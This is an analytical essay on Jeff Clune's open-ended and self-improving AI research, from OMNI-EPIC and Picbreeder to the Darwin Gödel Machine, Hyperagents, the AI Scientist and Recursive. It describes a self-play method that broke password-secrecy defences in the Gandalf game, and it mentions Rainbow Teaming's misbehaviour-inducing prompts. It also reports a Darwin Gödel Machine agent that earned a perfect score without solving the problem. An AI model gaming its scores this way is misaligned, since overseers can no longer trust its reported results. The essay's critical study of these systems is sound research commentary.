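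Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, criticise the whole stepping-stone tradition for reusing skills only episodically, meaning that an agent can replay an old skill in a similar situation but doesn't break it into parts that it can recombine elsewhere. The bridges fit this description because, although the language model combined two ideas, the robot took over one earlier network whole and trained it further. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate network for each task and offer no evidence that any of them generalises. Momennejad and Raileanu have so far only proposed an alternative, which is for training to reward reusable elementary operations.

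### How good is the evidence for OMNI-EPIC?

Starting from earlier networks seems to help. The robot learned a median of 63 per cent of 25 tasks when it did so, compared with 37 per cent when each network started from scratch, although the confidence intervals overlap. The language model's input also matters. When Faldor and colleagues hid the failed tasks from the model, the robot learned 7 tasks instead of 16, because the model kept proposing tasks the robot had already failed. The robot learned 5 when they showed the model random tasks instead of similar ones, and none when the prompt left out learnability. The paper shows only one run of each of these variants.

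The evidence for the model of interestingness itself is weaker. In a longer test without training, which assumed that the robot would solve every task, the full system produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or without the requests for interesting tasks. Faldor and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but they ran each version three times, which is too few for an exact form of their test to give a p-value below the usual 5 per cent threshold. In five runs with training, they also counted the tasks that were both solved and judged interesting by a foundation model. The full system again did better, and its count was still rising at the end, but this count partly measures whether one model agrees with another.

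Fifty people watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its task. They agreed with the automatic test 72.7 per cent of the time, but nobody asked them whether the tasks were interesting. Some of the disagreements may have arisen because the generated code checked for less than the task required. In one task, the robot must push a box to a wall, climb on the box and jump on top of the wall, but the test counts any contact with the wall as success.

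### Code and Darwin Completeness

Python can express any computation, so a model that writes Python could in principle create any environment that a computer can simulate. Clune's slides now list code and neural networks as the only two Darwin Complete encodings he has thought of. Code also makes this large space easier to search, because a language model that has learned from a great deal of human code can write a plausible environment, such as a bridge, directly instead of sifting through meaningless ones.

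Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC is not yet Darwin Complete, because it writes code for a single physics simulator, PyBullet. They suggest letting the model install other simulators or write new ones. Google DeepMind's Genie advanced the neural-network option by learning from online videos to generate playable worlds from a description or a picture. Clune proposes combining such models with open-ended search.

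### Foundation Model Self-Play

In self-play, an agent improves by competing against itself or its earlier versions. Its opponent gets stronger as it does, but the agent often settles on one way of winning. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) replaced the usual small adjustments to a neural network with a language model that writes each player as a program and can switch to a completely different strategy in one step.

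The simplest version keeps one program per side. The model receives both programs and the score, and rewrites each in turn to do better. A second version, based on novelty search, ignores the score and collects programs unlike those in its archive. The third, based on quality diversity, also adds any program that the model judges to be new. Otherwise, the program competes with the most similar one in the archive, and the better one stays. This is MAP-Elites without the grid, so nobody has to choose features such as height and weight in advance.

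Dharna and colleagues tried all three versions on Car Tag, a pursuit game from 1951, and on Gandalf, in which an attacker tries to make a language model reveal a secret password. In Car Tag, the programs used methods ranging from simple rules to tree search and reinforcement learning. Both the simplest version and the quality-diversity version beat strong human-designed strategies. In Gandalf, the method broke through six increasingly strong defences and could then fix the weaknesses it found. The quality-diversity version did best overall.

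Both games have a clear score, which can correct a poor judgement of novelty. Without a score, it is harder to tell whether a model is a good judge of what is interesting.

### Picbreeder with models in place of people

Picbreeder, which ran from 2008 until about 2016, was a website where visitors evolved images without a score. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the site mutated these to produce the next 15. Visitors could publish an image they liked, and anyone else could continue from it. Each image came from a small neural network that took the position of a pixel and returned its colour. Evolution changed the network's weights and added neurons and connections. The surviving records cover 9,758 published images. One line of descent went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car, though nobody trying to make a car would have started with a face. Such histories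 helped inspire novelty search.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with models that can read both images and text, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model started from random images or a published one, bred 20 generations and published the result. Each experiment had 2,000 sessions, and they ran it six times. They measured how well the archive covered a list of 1,824 everyday objects, how varied the images looked, and how varied their subjects were according to captions written by a model. Higher is better:

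| Who chose | Objects covered | Visual variety | Variety of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model, standard prompt | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With the standard prompt, the model found more recognisable objects than random choice, but its archive was hardly more varied. It published dozens of near-copies of the same fox and fishbone shapes. When Earle and colleagues gave it a memory of the whole session and asked it to explain how each published image was new, the variety of subjects rose only to 0.697. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro.

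Giving the model one of 1,000 invented personalities in each session brought its scores close to those of people. But 10 to 20 per cent of those archives consisted of noisy patterns that no one could interpret. These patterns still scored as highly varied on the measure of subjects, which is another example of Goodhart's law and a reason for caution when using foundation models to measure open-endedness.

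The experiment tested models from 2025 on small abstract images, so it doesn't show that a language model will choose robot tasks badly. But it suggests that a model can reject obvious duplicates and still keep choosing the same few things when its options are open. OMNI-EPIC guards against this by checking each proposal against its archive, but it uses the same kind of model to do the checking.

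### The skull and its copy

Picbreeder also let researchers see whether open-ended search produces different networks from ordinary training. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took the network that generates a Picbreeder image of a skull. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the image. The two networks' images look identical.

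Each neuron's output can also be drawn as an image, so the researchers could compare the networks' internal structure. In the evolved network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the images are a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the last layer, and changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation because the network stores one idea in several separate pieces, and those pieces interfere with unrelated ideas.

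They suspect that large language models have the same flaw. In their example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 is an early model, and they accept that such errors become rarer as models grow. But they reply that a network can be fractured inside and still give correct answers, as the network that copied the skull does. This may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test by behaviour alone. If the hypothesis is right, a model's judgement should be worst on subjects people have written least about, which is where an open-ended search would most need it.

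Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, retrained evolved and trained networks to change part of an image, for example to open and close a skull's mouth, and checked after each of 30 rounds whether the rest had changed. The evolved networks kept the rest of the image largely intact, while the trained ones degraded. When the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds forgot a lot, so the evolved networks' advantage depends on the change fitting their existing organisation. Training new networks to imitate that organisation also reduced forgetting, but by less.

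These experiments show that two networks can behave identically and still differ in how well they take further changes, but not that the lack of a fixed goal caused the difference. The evolved skull network grew from a smaller one as people chose among its variants at every step, while its copy began at full size with random weights. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that Picbreeder's method is a better way to train networks.

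### The 2019 forecast after large language models

Human data was at most an optional aid in Clune's 2019 plan, but it is central in his later slides. He argues there that an AI-GA is possible without a planet-sized computer because AI can now stand "on the shoulders of giant human datasets". This addresses the biggest weakness of the 2019 case, the amount of computation that evolution used.

His main example is Video Pre-Training, a 2022 project at OpenAI. An agent that explores Minecraft at random almost never makes anything valuable. The team trained a model to infer players' actions from video and used it to label 70,000 hours of online videos. They then trained a network to imitate the players. With further reinforcement learning, the network learned to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a person about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Clune argues that such training lets researchers skip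 most of evolution's 3.5 billion years and "leapfrog to the interesting part". His slides still describe AI-GAs as probably the fastest path to general AI.

On the opposing reading, the manual path succeeded. People, rather than algorithms, designed the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), chose next-word prediction as the training task, collected the text, and added further training on human feedback. On this reading, Clune was wrong that the main obstacle would be combining dozens of separately discovered parts, because a few parts and an enormous amount of data were enough to produce very capable systems.

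Clune has a reasonable reply, since he said in 2019 that if a few parts were enough, the work would look more like an AI-GA than like manual engineering. Language models learn most of their abilities from data, including one that nobody programmed, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. That data came from human culture, which Clune counts as an open-ended process, like natural evolution.

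But the 2019 argument was about algorithms that generate their own problems, and no algorithm generated human culture. Of the three pillars, only learned learning algorithms plausibly contributed much to language models, and even there people designed the training. The opposing reading therefore better explains how the current systems came about. It also fits Clune's forecast that the manual path would produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. His longer-term forecast remains open, but it has changed, because an open-ended search that relies on a language model to propose tasks, write worlds and judge what is interesting starts from what the manual path produced and so is no longer an alternative to it.

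## Self-improving agents, automated research and Recursive, 2024 to 2026

OMNI-EPIC used a language model to write worlds for a robot. From 2024, Clune's group used the same kind of search to write AI agents. An agent here is a language model and the code around it, such as its prompts, tools and the order of its steps.

People were designing agents by hand, but Hu, Lu and Clune expected learned designs to replace hand-made ones, as Clune had argued in 2019. Their algorithm in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Meta Agent Search, starts with an archive of hand-designed agents. A language model reads the archive and designs a new agent in Python. The algorithm tests the agent, adds it to the archive with its score, and repeats. The resulting agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading test and 14.4 on a maths test. On a set of visual puzzles, the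 best agent combined three ideas about feedback from iterations 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well at first.

The model that wrote the agents never changed, so better agents did not improve the search. In its next system, the group tried to use better agents to improve the search.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Then it loops:

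1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the logs of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if the child can still edit code.
5. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

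Since changing its own code is itself a coding task, an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself.

The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and have few children. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children, its weight in the draw is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

If one agent solves half its tasks and has four children, its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Another agent that solves only 30 per cent but has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

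Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts removed. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the best agent, on subsets of each benchmark:

| | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
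| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, always changes the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves tools for editing part of a file and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

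Both self-modification and the archive seem to help, but the table also shows that the version without self-modification gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the full system's 30. The version without an archive is a weak baseline because it has to build on every bad change. A version that always picks the best agent is a fairer comparison, and the full system beat it by 8 to 10 points. The versions ran for equal numbers of iterations, but a full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000. The repeated runs that Zhang and colleagues report are on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with little variation.

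They also put different language models into the finished agents. The SWE-bench agent's design raised a newer model's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, but the Polyglot agent's design raised the scores of two other models by only just over one point each.

The system relied mostly on its underlying language models, which it never changed. The benchmarks and the rules for picking parents and keeping children also stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could retrain the model, but they did not try this. In a side experiment with a different goal, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was supposed to measure.

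Other groups have built on the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. This is a more direct way to look for stepping stones than using the agent's own score.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its task and its method of self-improvement requiring the same skill. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not get better at editing its own code. People also wrote the step that proposes improvements, and the system cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes into a single program that can edit all of itself.

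On Polyglot, the new system gained about as much as the old one. It also learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, and its predictions were correct for 71 per cent of test papers. A version of the old system that the researchers had adapted to this task by hand scored 59 per cent, though the difference was not statistically significant. The new system's starting score on this task was zero only because its answers were in the wrong format.

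Zhang and colleagues also tested hyperagents on a new subject. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot training, froze the part that proposes changes, and had it improve an agent that graded solutions to olympiad maths problems. In 50 rounds the grader's score rose from 0 to 0.63. The original, undeveloped version of the part that proposes changes typically produced no improvement. Moving only the developed version of that part gave almost the full benefit (0.62), while moving only the part that solves tasks gave 0.10. So the system had learned something fairly general about improving agents. For instance, it had written itself a memory for lessons from earlier attempts.

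Some of that gain again came from getting answers into the right format. When the researchers let the whole program keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and runs from scratch reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference. Experience gave the system a head start, but there's little sign that it raised the score the system could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues say that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The tasks, the tests and the language model stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

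### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist applies an archive of ideas to AI research. Clune built it with colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the University of Oxford. They released a first version in 2024, and *Nature* published their paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026.

The system first builds an archive of research ideas in a given area of machine learning and searches the literature to discard those that are not new. Then it writes code and runs experiments. The first version needed a person to supply a working program as a starting point. The later version writes its own program and explores many variants in a branching search, debugging failed experiments and developing promising ones. Finally, the system writes a paper, and an automated reviewer scores it.

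Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The researchers withdrew the high-scoring paper, as they had planned to do regardless of the outcome. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it.

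This was the first stage of review at a workshop that accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so one success in three is below the workshop's average. The main conference accepted 32 per cent, and Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for it. They had not edited the papers, but they had picked the most promising results at each stage. They point out that the same papers would have appeared without this filtering, along with others and at greater cost, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes judging such systems partly by how much human work remains hidden in the result, and selection was a substantial part of that work here.

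The automated reviewer might eventually take over that selection. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66 per cent, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier experiment. It would have accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the human reviewers, but it rejected fewer of the papers that the conference accepted. Lu and colleagues also used this reviewer to show a clear trend of improvement in The AI Scientist's papers with newer language models, although the reviewer is lenient.

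Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the first version independently. Coding errors stopped five of its 12 experiments. The system mistook well-known techniques for new ones, and several papers contained invented numbers. One experiment was meant to save energy but used more computation, and the system reported the better accuracy as a success. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that a complete paper cost $6 to $15 and took three and a half hours of human work. Their criticisms apply to an early system running on a 2024 model, and the later version removed some of its limits.

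In an editorial that also appears as The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026), *Nature*'s own editors described the workshop paper's finding as perhaps "unusually underwhelming", but they were interested in how the work was done. In UBC's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune imagines communities of AI agents that build on one another's discoveries without end. The workshop test provides little evidence about that possibility, because it judged single papers and none of them built on another.

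### Recursive

In January 2026 Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive) with Richard Socher, who runs it, and others including Yuandong Tian, a former research director at Meta. Socher told Axios in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) that "AI is code, and AI can code". If this loop can be closed correctly, he said, AI could automate the scientific method. Recursive wants to build an AI that poses its own research questions, answers them and learns from each round. GV, one of the company's main investors, writes in *Recursive Superintelligence* that open-ended algorithms are the way to do this.

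The company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). In May it had fewer than 30 employees and no product.

Its first technical results came from a system that does AI research on three public benchmarks. In NanoChat Autoresearch, the aim is to train the best small language model on a small computing budget. The NanoGPT Speedrun is a race to train a small model as fast as possible, and SOL-ExecBench has 235 tasks in writing fast low-level code for AI chips. Recursive presented these figures at AI Engineer (2026), a conference:

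| | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| NanoChat, prediction error (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT, training time in seconds | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench, score (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The NanoGPT gain is under 3 per cent, but it follows 83 successive records set by people, and Recursive says it is at least as large as recent human gains. The NanoChat result is more impressive because the new method reaches the old error level 1.3 times as fast.

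It's less clear how much such records matter for large models. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 18 models on a related NanoGPT task 153 times for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, and was not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of race would scale up or be used in real training. The results also don't show a closed loop, because improving a small test model is different from improving the system that does the research.

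In October the company released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reports that Recursive's own AI did much of the work of building it. This is closer to the company's goal because an AI system helped build a model that people can use, but Flint would have to help build its successor to complete the self-improvement loop.

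### Clune's forecast and the problem of verification

Clune told *Der Spiegel* in July 2026 that he saw about a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*). He compared it with image generation, which was poor before 2016 and startlingly good a few years later. He thinks solutions already exist for every obstacle and only need refining.

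Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives an earlier forecast than Clune, with odds of at least 60 per cent that AI systems will train their own successors before 2029, according to deeptechstars in *Recursive self-improvement, explained*. The two may be forecasting different events, and Clune's figures are harder to judge because he has not said what would count as his forecast coming true.

Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, gave Schlak two objections. One is that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. A truly self-improving system would need only the overall goal and would work out the smaller ones.

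In Clune's research, a language model decided what to change about each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and OMNI-EPIC invented its own tasks. But nobody in this line of work has yet properly combined the two approaches. People chose the benchmarks for both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, and both papers leave generating new tasks to future work.

Yang's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the loop may stop after one round if an AI can't tell whether its latest change is good. He calls verification "the real gap". Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80 per cent of their code, but Schlak reports that they have to check it line by line.

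Recursive's choice of benchmarks fits this objection. The company explains in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that the tasks suit automation because they have clear metrics, little random variation, and tests that can be hardened against cheating. The AI Scientist had no such measure of a good paper, and people selected from its output.

The need for verification is a particular problem for Clune, because his method depends on recognising which unproven ideas are worth keeping. An archive helps by storing ideas before anyone knows their value, but something still has to choose which ones to develop. The best reply is that much AI research is verifiable. Training speed, prediction error and chip efficiency are easy to measure, and a system that improved only those might still speed up progress a great deal.

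There is some evidence that AI already does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio (2026), who discusses the estimate in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. Even if the estimate is right, it measures how much faster people work with AI. Yang accepts that AI makes developers faster and denies only that this amounts to self-improvement.

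### Clune's reasons for doing the work

In 2026 Clune published an essay, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He writes that he has lost sleep over the question for more than a decade. He also accepts that open-ended algorithms carry risks of their own, which he has described since 2019.

He argues that the benefits outweigh the risks. Superintelligence could cure all diseases, end poverty and give everyone an excellent education almost free, and during any delay people would die whom a cure would have saved. But the essay does not estimate the risks, so readers cannot check the comparison. The best argument for restraint is that most of the benefits would still be available after a delay, whereas a catastrophe could remove them for good. This argument holds even for someone who thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Some critics go much further, including a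 physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

Clune also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, as he argued in 2019, and that careful people should therefore be among those who build it. He has a point about individual researchers, because many well-funded companies are working on this and would continue if only the researchers who worry about safety left.

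Even if the technology is inevitable, its timing can change. Another company with $650 million may bring it forward and put pressure on rivals, who can all use the same argument. Clune himself forecasts an even chance that it is more than five years away, which would give governments time to act. Some people in the industry think the pace can be changed. Newsroom America lists a September 2026 plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the growth of capabilities, partly because of recursive self-improvement, and an October conference where speakers debated hard limits on how intelligent AI may become. Neither shows that a slowdown would hold, but the plan does show that the head of a leading developer considers one worth attempting, which is hard to reconcile with treating the current pace as given.

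Clune's most distinctive argument for open-ended search is that it can make AI safer. Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses quality diversity to generate many different prompts that make a model misbehave. Variety helps because a search for the single most effective prompt could keep finding versions of the same trick. In Automated Capability Discovery (2025), Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Clune had models explore what models can do, to find surprising abilities and failures. Clune also cites Foundation Model Self-Play, which found and fixed weaknesses in a model's defences. He argues that such methods can help developers understand failures and patch them automatically.

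Finding failures this way is useful, though a search that finds many can't show that none are left. Automatic patching is riskier. In the Darwin Gödel Machine side experiment, which tested this idea by trying to make a model more reliable, one agent got a perfect score without solving the problem. Another agent in the same run made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2, so the approach can work, but a system that selected by score alone would have kept the wrong agent. Researchers can also run searches like Rainbow Teaming on existing models without building self-improving AI, so the value of these searches is a weak reason to build it.
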